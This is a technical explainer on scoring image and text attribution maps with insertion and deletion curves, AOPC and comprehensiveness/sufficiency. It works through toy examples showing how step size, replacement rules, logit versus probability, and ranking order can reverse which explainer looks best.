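# Evaluating feature attributions with insertion and deletion curves, and the bias that hyperparameter search brings into comparisons

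## What attribution maps claim and why removal is used to test them

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. The parts, or features, may be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The list of scores is called an *attribution map*. Researchers usually draw an image's map as a coloured overlay, so it is also called a "heatmap" or "saliency map". An *explainer* is a feature attribution method together with its settings.

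*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that the many existing explainers can give conflicting maps for the same model and input. Anyone choosing an explainer therefore needs a test. The usual test removes features in the order of their scores and measures how fast the model's output changes. Its most common form yields two curves. The *deletion curve* tracks the model's output as features are removed from the input, highest-scored first. The *insertion curve* tracks the output as features are added back to an emptied input in the same order.

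### One image and one sentence

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attribution as a vector with one entry per input dimension. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features, the explainer returns $d$ numbers, and sorting them from largest to smallest ranks the features. Some explainers return only non-negative scores. Others return signed scores, with positive values marking evidence for the output and negative values marking evidence against it.

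Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) open *RISE* with a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detects both sheep and a cow in it. The attribution map for the "cow" output has its high scores on the one black sheep, and the authors suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. Each output has its own map, and the one for "sheep" has its high scores on the white animals.

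Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as a positive review. A map for that label might give "superb" a large positive score, "thin" a negative one, and "the" and "is" scores near zero. *What is relevant in a text document?* produces such scores, one per input variable for each possible class.

Both maps are claims about the classifier, not about sheep or films. The "cow" map is correct if the black sheep's pixels raised the cow score, even though the photograph contains no cow.

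### The explainers and what each leaves open

The oldest explainers in common use for deep networks rely on gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency, which scores a pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. This derivative measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the user must decide how to merge them (the original method keeps the largest absolute value). Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, $x \odot \nabla_x f(x)$, to sharpen the map. It has few settings, but its scores depend on how the input is scaled, because a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero.

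Raw gradients make noisy maps, and two further methods try to calm them. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which leaves the noise level and the number of copies to choose. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a starting input $x_0$, often a black image, to the real input:

$$(x - x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla_x f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

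The user picks the starting input and the number of points at which to evaluate the integral.

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the internal layers of the network. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its activations, sums them and sets negative values to zero. On ResNet50 this gives a map of only 7 × 7 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The user can change both the layer and the enlargement method. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides what it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP as a set of constraints and states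 that different algorithms can satisfy them and give different results. The user therefore has to choose a propagation rule and its constants. The epsilon rule adds a small stabilising term $\epsilon$ to the denominator, while the alpha-beta rule weights positive and negative contributions separately.

The remaining four explainers use only the model's outputs. Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*) covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score drops. The user chooses the patch size, the step between patches and the covering colour. LIME divides the image into superpixels (small regions of similar pixels), switches random subsets of them off, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses that linear model's weights as the attribution scores. The user sets the segmentation, the number of samples, how heavily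 to weight samples close to the original, and a penalty on complexity.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature joins each possible subset of the others. Since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model. The user chooses the sample size and the values that replace absent features. RISE, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues in the paper of the same name, multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. They drew masks on a 7 × 7 grid with each cell visible half the time, and used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives the formulas for most of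 the methods above.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution map reflects what the model used. *Plausibility* is how convincing the map looks to a person. Papers don't use these terms consistently. "Fidelity" often means faithfulness, and Subhash and colleagues found that different papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

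The first automatic measures tested plausibility. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit if its highest-scored pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier might output "car" largely because of the road. If it does, a faithful map highlights the road, and this counts as a miss because the box marks the car rather than the classifier's evidence.

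Blank pixels can also be evidence. Bach and colleagues studied a network that reads handwritten digits and found that its LRP maps gave high scores to empty background, such as the open top of a "4", which distinguishes it from a "9". When they altered these background pixels, the network's score for the correct digit fell fast. Comparing the maps with a mask of the pen strokes would have counted those high background scores as errors.

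A plausible map can also contain no information about the model. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some explainers produce similar-looking maps for a trained network and one with random weights, and Fel reproduces the result. One proposed reason is that these explainers mostly trace the outlines in the image, and an outline of a cat looks like a good explanation of "cat" even if the network has learned nothing.

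An attribution map usually cannot be checked against a correct one, because producing the correct map would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning, and researchers use explainers because they lack that knowledge. Inspecting the map is not enough either. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that when a map looks wrong, a person cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the map correctly exposes a flaw in the model. Wrongly accepting a map because it looks right is more dangerous, since it can strengthen trust in a flawed model.

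### The reasoning behind removal

Removal tests don't need a known correct map because they check attributions against the model's own behavior. If a map is right that "superb" contributed most to the positive label, deleting "superb" should lower the positive score more than deleting "the" would. By the same reasoning, removing features in order from the highest ranked to the lowest should lower the score quickly. If two explainers rank the features of the same input differently, the one whose order lowers the score faster has the better claim to faithfulness. The test needs no human labels, and it uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it can compare explainers that report on different scales.

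A fall in the score is evidence that the erased pixels mattered only if the loss of information caused it. The score may also fall because a half-erased photograph resembles nothing in the training data. Redundancy can also keep the score high when important pixels are erased. If a picture contains two black sheep and either is enough for the classifier to predict "cow", erasing the first may change the score little even though the map ranked it correctly. The rate at which the score falls is informative mainly when compared with the rate for another explainer or a random removal order.

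Bach and colleagues ran an early version, pixel flipping, on handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from −1 (white) to 1 (black). They multiplied pixels by −1, starting with the highest-scored, and averaged the network's predictions over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The score for the correct digit fell sharply, but it fell only slowly when they started with pixels whose LRP scores were near zero. They acknowledged that digits favour their method somewhat, because a network learns them well and probably in a way that resembles human reading. They also saw that flipping would not carry over to photographs, where a grey box that hides a flower would fail to hide a grey road.

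Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first (MoRF), until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. LRP produced the steepest falls on all three sets. A random order served as the control, and gradient saliency did worse than random on one data set.

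The RISE paper gave the test its present form and names. Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion by setting pixels to a constant value, and added insertion, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in order of importance. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where smaller is better for deletion and larger is better for insertion. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Later papers usually credit the two metrics to this work, though Fel notes that Samek and colleagues, among others, had already proposed similar ones under other names.

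In both comparisons, the people who designed the test had also designed the winning explainer. That does not make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want comparisons by others, such as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). In its tests on ImageNet photographs, no explainer had the best score on both measures. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, while LRP with the epsilon rule and a related method, DeepLIFT, had the best deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE.

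Researchers still use insertion and deletion curves, though they have many other metrics to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, describe the two curves as widely accepted measures of whether a map captures how a model works, and rank nine explainers by insertion area minus deletion area on four image classifiers. Their own explainer, which they trained to optimise these curves, comes first on average. Medical researchers also use removal tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* applies pixel flipping to 70 chest X-rays to compare Grad-CAM with LIME.

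### Two sets of settings

Every score from such a test depends on two sets of choices. *Explainer settings* control the method that makes the map, such as the number of masks in RISE, the noise level in SmoothGrad, or the propagation rule in LRP. The evaluation has its own *metric settings*, which determine what replaces a removed feature, how many features are removed at each step, and how much of the image the curve covers. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that most studies run the curve over all pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. The chest X-ray comparison used two removal units, blacking out single pixels for Grad-CAM and whole segments for LIME.

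Many papers use "baseline" for both the black image from which Integrated Gradients starts and the black that covers deleted pixels. This can obscure the fact that the starting image is a setting of the explainer, while the covering colour is a setting of the metric. Fel warns that a metric may favour explainers that share its baseline.

A researcher can search the explainer's settings or the metric's settings for a better score. Changing an explainer setting changes the map, so a search may find a better explainer or only one that suits the metric. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, ran a grid search over the patch grid of their own explainer on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the best grid size differed between insertion and deletion. Changing a metric setting leaves the maps unchanged but alters the scores and possibly the ranking of the explainers.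 Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting image for insertion partly because it raised the scores of all methods.

Methods can receive unequal tuning effort even without a deliberate hyperparameter search. The RISE paper chose the number of masks for its own explainer empirically for each network, but kept LIME at the 1,000 samples specified in its published code. We can't tell from the results how much of the gap LIME would have closed with similar tuning. Samek and colleagues took the constants for LRP unchanged from the earlier paper. With those constants, the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule, but they expected the difference to disappear if both were tuned.

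## Computing the curves and their areas

To compute an insertion or deletion curve, the evaluator first uses the attribution map to set the order of the features. The evaluator then repeatedly edits the input, runs the model and records one number, without using the map again.

1. Run the model on the intact input and pick the class to explain, usually the one with the highest score. Track that class for the whole curve, even if another class overtakes it along the way.
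2. Reduce the map to one score per feature and sort the features from highest to lowest. A colour image needs some merging first: Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, sum the scores of the red, green and blue channels.
3. Cut the sorted list into groups, for example of 224 pixels each.
4. For deletion, start from the intact input and overwrite the first group with replacement values (black, blur or noise, for example). For insertion, start from an input made up entirely of replacement values and put the first group's original values back.
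5. Run the model on the edited input and record the score of the chosen class.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the next group, keeping all earlier edits, until no group remains.
7. Plot the scores against the fraction of features edited, and compute the area under the curve. Average the areas over many inputs.

The ranking comes from the attribution map of the intact input and stays fixed as features are removed, so the test evaluates only the explanation of that input.

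### From a curve to a number

Let $v(S)$ be the class score when the features in the set $S$ keep their original values and replacement values stand in for all the others. There are $d$ features in total. Write $[d]$ for the full set and $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-ranked features. After $k$ edits, the heights of the deletion and insertion curves are

$$D_k = v([d]\setminus T_k), \qquad I_k = v(T_k).$$

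The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{D_{k-1}+D_k}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{I_{k-1}+I_k}{2}.$$

With groups of $g$ features, only every $g$-th height is available and each strip is $g/d$ wide.

Some papers skip the trapezoids. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* takes the plain average of the heights after 1, 2, and so on up to $S$ pixels, which leaves out the starting point. Samek and colleagues measure the area over the deletion curve instead of under it. Their AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is

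$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, most relevant first, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets average over all images. A larger AOPC is better. For a single image it equals the intact score minus the mean height of the first $L+1$ points on the deletion curve.

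A common way to get one number out of two curves is to subtract:

$$F = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}.$$

Møller and colleagues report this difference as "faithfulness". *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) does the same, but scores wavelet coefficients (components of a signal at a given position and scale) instead of pixels.

For a photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues obtained a deletion area of 0.27 and interpreted it to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. This interpretation works if the score stays near one and then drops sharply to zero. A score that declines gradually can produce the same area, so the curve itself is worth plotting.

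### Four features, two rankings

Suppose an input has four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of them present (1) or absent (0), and the model's score is

$$0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 0.2\,(a \text{ and } d).$$

The last term adds 0.2 only if $a$ and $d$ are both present. The intact input scores 1.0 and the empty one 0.1. Ranking A orders the features $a, b, c, d$, and ranking B orders them $a, d, b, c$. Removing or restoring one feature at a time gives these heights:

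| Features edited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranking A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3125 |
| Deletion, ranking B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3875 |
| Insertion, ranking A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6375 |
| Insertion, ranking B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6625 |

For ranking A's deletion curve, the trapezoid rule gives an area of $(1.0/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2)/4 = 0.3125$. The same rule gives the other areas.

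Ranking A does better on deletion and ranking B does better on insertion because $a$ and $d$ interact. Deletion removes $a$ first under both rankings. Without $a$, feature $d$ contributes nothing, so removing it second, as B does, has no effect. In the insertion test, $a$ is already present when $d$ is added, and $d$ then adds 0.2, twice what $c$ adds. This gain comes at the second step under B but at the last step under A. Both results are correct, since the value of $d$ depends on which other features are present.

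Subtracting the areas gives 0.325 for A and 0.275 for B, so A scores higher overall. A reader who sees only these differences can't tell that B did better on one of the two curves.

The same tension appears with real images, in the grid search of *Making Sense of Dependence*. As the patch grid became finer and the maps sharper, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. According to the paper, a map scores well on deletion if it pinpoints a small decisive region, whereas insertion starts from an empty image, so a more spread-out map scores better by also bringing in secondary evidence. The paper, whose own explainer does best on deletion, argues for preferring that metric because the edited images start out close to the original.

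The choice between trapezoids and plain averages matters much less. Ranking A's deletion curve has an area of 0.3125 by the trapezoid rule, an average height of 0.36 over all five points, and an average of 0.20 without the starting point. Switching conventions shifts or rescales all the scores together, because the two endpoints of a full curve are the same for every ranking, so the order of the rankings doesn't change. The gap between conventions also shrinks as the number of features grows. The choice needs more care when comparing numbers from different papers, or when curves stop early and the last height therefore depends on the ranking.

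### What counts as a good area

With $L = 4$, ranking A has an AOPC of 0.64 and ranking B has 0.58. Checking all 24 possible orders shows that the highest AOPC on this model is 0.64 and the lowest is 0.36. Another model would have different limits, so an AOPC of 0.64 might be mediocre there. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this with toy models and concludes that many influential studies were wrong to compare raw AOPC values across models. It proposes a normalised score instead, but notes that calculating it takes a lot of computation. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four features to about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for a sentence of twenty words.

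A random order is a reference point that takes less computation, and Samek and colleagues plot their AOPC values relative to one. In the four-feature example, a random ranking has an average area of 0.508 for both deletion and insertion. The two averages are equal because reversing a random order gives another random order. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the two areas is zero under random ordering, however the features interact. Zero is therefore a natural reference point for insertion minus deletion, provided that both curves use the same replacement rule. When insertion uses blur and deletion uses black, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' version, the average score of a random ranking can be above or below zero.

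Regression models need one more adjustment, because their outputs have no natural minimum or maximum. For example, Hama and colleagues work with house prices, where neither end of the curve is near zero. They draw a straight line between the curve's two endpoints and measure the area between the line and the curve. In the four-feature example, the line runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and the area under it is 0.55. The area under ranking A's insertion curve is 0.0875 larger than that, and the area under ranking B's is 0.1125 larger. If the features don't interact, the average area for a random order equals the area under the line. In this example, the interaction lowers that average to 0.508, slightly below the line's 0.55.

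### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency on text

Researchers who work on language often evaluate a *rationale*, a set of words or sentences that supposedly supports the output, without ranking the words inside it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text data sets with human-marked rationales and proposed two measures of faithfulness to go with them. For an input $x$, a rationale $R$ and the model's probability $m(\cdot)_j$ for the class $j$ that it originally predicted, they are

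$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus R)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(R)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability drops when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good, despite the name.

To apply these measures to an attribution map, evaluators usually take the $k$ highest-scored words as the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then the drop in the deletion curve after $k$ words, and sufficiency is how far the insertion curve is still below the intact score at that point. Each measure uses one point on its curve, while the area uses all of them. Averaging comprehensiveness over several values of $k$ gives AOPC, except that AOPC also includes a zero term at the start.

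The disagreement between the two tests also carries over. With $k = 3$, ranking A's rationale is $\{a, b, c\}$, with a comprehensiveness of 0.9 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Ranking B's is $\{a, b, d\}$, with 0.8 and 0.1. A is therefore better on comprehensiveness and B on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that choosing between them is not neutral. In their view, the choice is justified by what the explanation is used to claim in its particular setting. If a lender lists reasons for refusing a loan, for example, the choice depends on whether the lender is claiming that these factors were enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on them.

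### Two removal orders and two meanings of "deletion"

Standard deletion removes the most relevant features first (MoRF). Removing the least relevant first (LeRF) tests the other end of the ranking, and a good map should then keep the score high for as long as possible. Under ranking A, the LeRF order is $d, c, b, a$ and the heights are

$$1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.1.$$

This is ranking A's insertion curve read from right to left. The match is no accident. After $k$ LeRF removals the $d-k$ highest-ranked features remain, and an insertion run passes through exactly the same input after $d-k$ restorations:

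$$\mathrm{LeRF}_k = v(T_{d-k}) = I_{d-k}.$$

The LeRF area and the insertion area are therefore equal, so there is no need to compute both. This holds only if both runs use the same replacement rule. LeRF deletion with black pixels and insertion into a blurred image produce different intermediate images, so their areas can differ. MoRF deletion is a separate measurement in either case, because its intermediate inputs lack the top features.

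Møller and colleagues define the deletion curve differently from most of the literature, and their statement that the two areas sum to one depends on it. Their formula is

$$c_{\text{del}}(i) = 1 - v(T_{d-i}).$$

The formula keeps the top $d-i$ features, so it removes the least relevant first, and then subtracts the score from one. (The sentence introducing it describes removal in order of decreasing relevance, which would be MoRF.) For ranking A, the deletion heights are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, with an area of 0.3625, so the insertion and deletion areas sum to $0.6375 + 0.3625 = 1$. For ranking B, the deletion area is 0.3375, and the sum is also one. With standard MoRF deletion, the sums are 0.95 and 1.05. The paper's own areas are plain averages, for which the sum differs from one by the difference between the intact and empty scores divided by $d$, which is large for four features but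 negligible for an image.

The choice of deletion formula reverses the comparison between A and B. A has the lower deletion area under MoRF, and B has the lower one under LeRF. Insertion minus deletion is 0.325 for A and 0.275 for B under MoRF, and these values swap under LeRF. If both curves use the same replacement rule, the LeRF version of the difference equals twice the insertion area minus one, so the deletion test adds no information.

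In their experiments, Møller and colleagues use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, so the two areas no longer sum to one. Taken literally, their formula still turns the deletion test into an insertion test that starts from a black image. The combined score therefore never measures how the model responds to an otherwise intact image without its most important pixels, which is what deletion was designed to test. Before comparing deletion areas across papers, it is worth checking the code to see which pixels are removed first.

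### When one ranking is best at every size

A ranking commits itself at every size simultaneously: its top ten features must include its top nine. The model is under no such obligation. Møller and colleagues call the favourable case *monotonicity*. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that gives the highest score when only those features are present. Monotonicity holds if

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad \text{for every } n,$$

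so that the best set of each size grows out of the one before it. Listing the features in the order in which they join produces a ranking whose insertion curve is as high as possible at every point, and therefore has the largest possible area.

The four-feature example satisfies this condition. The best single feature is $a$, which scores 0.5. The best pairs are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,d\}$, which tie at 0.7, and the best triple is $\{a,b,d\}$, which scores 0.9. The ranking $a, b, d, c$ and ranking B both insert a best set at each size, and no other ranking has a larger insertion area than their 0.6625.

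The condition can easily fail. For example, suppose three features give the score $0.1 + 0.3p + 0.6\,(q \text{ and } r)$. The best single feature is $p$, but the best pair is $\{q, r\}$, so no ranking can start with both. The ranking $p, q, r$ has the insertion heights 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, and the ranking $q, r, p$ has 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0. The first is higher after one feature and the second is higher after two, but both have an area of exactly 0.45, so the area can't be used to tell which ranking starts with the most informative pair.

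Monotonicity as defined here concerns features that are kept, so it guarantees the best insertion curve but not the best MoRF deletion curve. Møller and colleagues extend their conclusion to deletion, which is correct for their LeRF definition. The extension fails for standard MoRF deletion, even in the four-feature example, where no ranking is best on both tests. Ranking A has the lowest possible MoRF area, 0.3125, but not the highest insertion area. The ranking $a, b, d, c$ has the highest insertion area, but its MoRF area is 0.3375.

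The conflict disappears in an additive model, where each feature changes the score by a fixed amount whatever else is present. Sorting by that amount is optimal for both tests. Hama and colleagues show that this also holds when an increasing function is applied to an additive model, as in logistic regression, because such a function never changes which of two subsets scores higher. Sorting by Shapley value is also optimal for these models, but it may not be when features interact. In the four-feature example, the Shapley values are 0.5 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$, and 0.1 each for $c$ and $d$, since the interaction's 0.2 splits evenly between $a$ and $d$. If $c$'s value were slightly more than 0.1, the Shapley order would be $a, b, c, d$, although insertion would still do better with $d$ ahead of $c$. Nevertheless, sorting by KernelSHAP's estimates did best overall when Hama and colleagues compared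 six methods on house-price and particle-physics data.

Møller and colleagues concede that the monotonicity assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but argue that every method that produces a single map relies on it implicitly, since otherwise it would need a separate map for each size of feature set. That seems too strong. A single map does commit to one order, but the order can be a compromise between sizes, and the area is one way to decide which compromise is best. However, a good area doesn't guarantee that the top ten features are the best ten.

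### Probability or logit, negative scores and ties

A classifier produces a raw number for each class, the *logit*, and then converts all the logits together into probabilities. Shanklin and colleagues allow either to serve as the score, while Petsiuk and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues use the probability. The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a two-class model explains an input with three features, and two rankings give these deletion curves in logits:

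- ranking P: 6, 1, 1, −3
- ranking Q: 6, 6, −3, −3

In logits, the areas are 1.17 for P and 1.50 for Q, so P wins. In probabilities, they are 0.66 and 0.52, so Q wins. The winner changes because a fall from 6 to 1 is most of the total drop in logits but lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.73. Probabilities stay between zero and one, which prevents a few images with extreme logits from dominating an average. Their drawback is that, with more than two classes, they also depend on the logits of the other classes. Erasing a patch may lower the probability of "cow" because the logit for "horse" rose, even though the logit for "cow" did not change.

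When attribution scores can be negative, features can be ranked by signed score or by absolute value. Suppose the positive score for the earlier review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", is 0.4, plus 0.5 if "superb" is present, minus 0.3 if "thin" is present, and that the only other feature, "the", has no effect. Sorting by signed score gives "superb", "the", "thin". The deletion curve is then 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, with an area of 0.23. It rises at the end because deleting "thin" removes evidence against the label. Sorting by absolute value moves "thin" into second place, which raises the deletion area to 0.33 and lowers the insertion area from 0.77 to 0.67. Signed order suits both metrics because they measure support for one class. Explainers that discard the sign, such as gradient saliency, are at a disadvantage because they can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against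 it. Negative evidence also explains how a sufficiency score can drop below zero, since "superb" alone scores 0.9, more than the whole sentence.

Ties are common, for example among the pixels of a LIME superpixel or across the areas that Grad-CAM sets to zero. Møller and colleagues break ties by a deterministic rule. This makes the result repeatable, but if the rule follows pixel position, the tied area will be edited progressively from one corner. In the Shapley example above, features $c$ and $d$ tie at 0.1, and placing $d$ before $c$ raises the insertion area from 0.6375 to 0.6625, which is the whole difference between rankings A and B. It is fairer to edit all tied features in a single step or to average over several random tie-breaks. Both methods give 0.65 here.

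### Step size and the number of model runs

Each point on a curve requires one run of the model. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a curve that changes one pixel at a time needs about 50,000 runs. Nine explainers, 1,000 images and two curves each would require about 900 million runs. Changing pixels in groups of 224 reduces the total to about four million. Random replacement values multiply the number of runs, because the evaluator has to repeat each one to average out the noise. Samek and colleagues used ten repeats per image and needed about five million runs per ranking method and data set. They report that two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation, and they considered this computing time when choosing the number of images.

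Larger steps need fewer runs but lose detail. If the evaluator edits the four features two at a time, the deletion areas rise from 0.3125 to 0.375 for ranking A and from 0.3875 to 0.475 for ranking B, because the straight line from the first point to the second passes above the early dip. The insertion areas become identical because both curves now go from 0.1 to 0.7 to 1.0, skipping the only point at which they differed. Real curves often change fastest in the first few percent of the pixels, so when runs are limited, small steps are more useful at the beginning than at the end.

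A simple bound helps with choosing the step size. If a curve only falls or only rises, and its total change is $r$, the trapezoid area from $K$ equal steps is within $r/(2K)$ of the area at full resolution. For a probability, 100 steps keep the error to at most 0.005. A curve that both rises and falls needs more steps for the same bound, because $r$ is then the sum of all its rises and falls. This matters for regression, where Hama and colleagues note that the path is often far from monotone.

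The alternative is to evaluate the curve at a few random points. Møller and colleagues draw a random set $\mathcal{J}$ of $n$ sizes between 1 and $d$ and average the heights there:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{J}} I_i.$$

On average over the draws, this equals the plain average of the full curve. To bound the error of a single draw, they treat the $d$ heights as a fixed collection of numbers from which they sample without replacement. The heights along a curve are far from independent, but that doesn't matter here, since the randomness comes only from the choice of points. Their bound on the probability of missing the true area by more than $t$ is

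$$2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{\big(1-\tfrac{n-1}{d}\big)\,r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest point of the curve. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with the number of points, and the factor $1-(n-1)/d$ gives extra credit for having covered part of the curve already. The standard inequality of this type has $r^2$ where the paper prints $r$. For probabilities $r$ is at most one, so the printed version is merely more cautious, but for logits it could promise too much.

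In the worst case, $r = 1$, the formula requires about 730 points to get within 0.05 of the true area with 95% probability, and about 13,500 to get within 0.01. For a single image's area, evenly spaced points are usually more efficient. Random points are useful when an algorithm must estimate the area repeatedly with little compute, as in the training of Møller and colleagues' explainer, which uses six points per image, one from each sixth of the range. Averaging over many images also reduces the error, as long as new random points are drawn for each image.

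Explainers should be compared at the same points. Suppose an evaluator estimates the insertion areas of rankings A and B from two sizes each. With sizes 1 and 2 for A and sizes 3 and 4 for B, the estimates are 0.60 and 0.95, and nearly all of the gap comes from the choice of sizes. With sizes 1 and 3 for both, the estimates are 0.65 and 0.70, and all of the gap comes from the rankings.

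## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so an evaluator has to replace the pixels being removed. The *replacement rule*, also called the baseline, imputer or occlusion strategy, determines the new values. Some models, such as vision transformers, do allow real removal. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so it can run on the remaining patches alone. For other models, every deletion and insertion score depends on the replacement rule.

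### What each rule takes "missing" to mean

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, write the score of a partly removed input as an average over possible fills:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\big[f(x_S, X)\big],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the pixels that keep their values, $X$ fills the gaps, and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the fills. A constant colour is the simplest case, with only one possible fill. A *marginal* fill ignores the kept pixels, as when a patch comes from a randomly chosen training image. A *conditional* fill depends on them, as when a generative model paints in what the surroundings suggest.

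| Rule | What goes into the gap | What "missing" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The value 0, often black | The pixel has no signal |
| Mean | The average colour of the data set | The pixel is typical |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same region | The detail is gone but the coarse colour remains |
| Noise | Random values | The pixel is unrelated to its neighbours |
| Shuffling | The same pixels in a different order | The arrangement is gone but the colours remain |
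| Borrowed patch | Part of another image | The content comes from an unrelated scene |
| Generated fill | The output of an inpainting algorithm or generative model | The pixel is whatever its surroundings suggest |

A zero fill can't remove a feature whose value is already zero, and any other constant fill has the same problem where it matches the image. For example, filling the open top of the handwritten "4" with the background colour changes nothing, so those pixels get no credit in the test. The sign flip that Bach and colleagues used avoided this by replacing each removed pixel with its opposite value, which turned blank paper into ink. Zero also isn't always black, because many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the image reaches the network, which makes zero the mean.

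Whether the mean colour is a neutral replacement depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks with the same architecture. The standard network soon lost confidence as mean-coloured patches covered the image. The other, trained with much heavier image augmentation, still predicted the right class on heavily covered images. They conclude that it had learned to ignore flat patches. Looking at the covered images would not explain the difference.

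Even natural-looking replacements can distort the model's score. When Blücher and colleagues filled gaps with pieces of other training images, the model's confidence fell steeply because the borrowed pieces conflicted with what was left of the original. Noise adds a texture of its own. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) runs pixel flipping with zeros and with random noise, and argues that isolated pixels contribute to the fall in the score, along with the loss of information. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) instead uses a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts.

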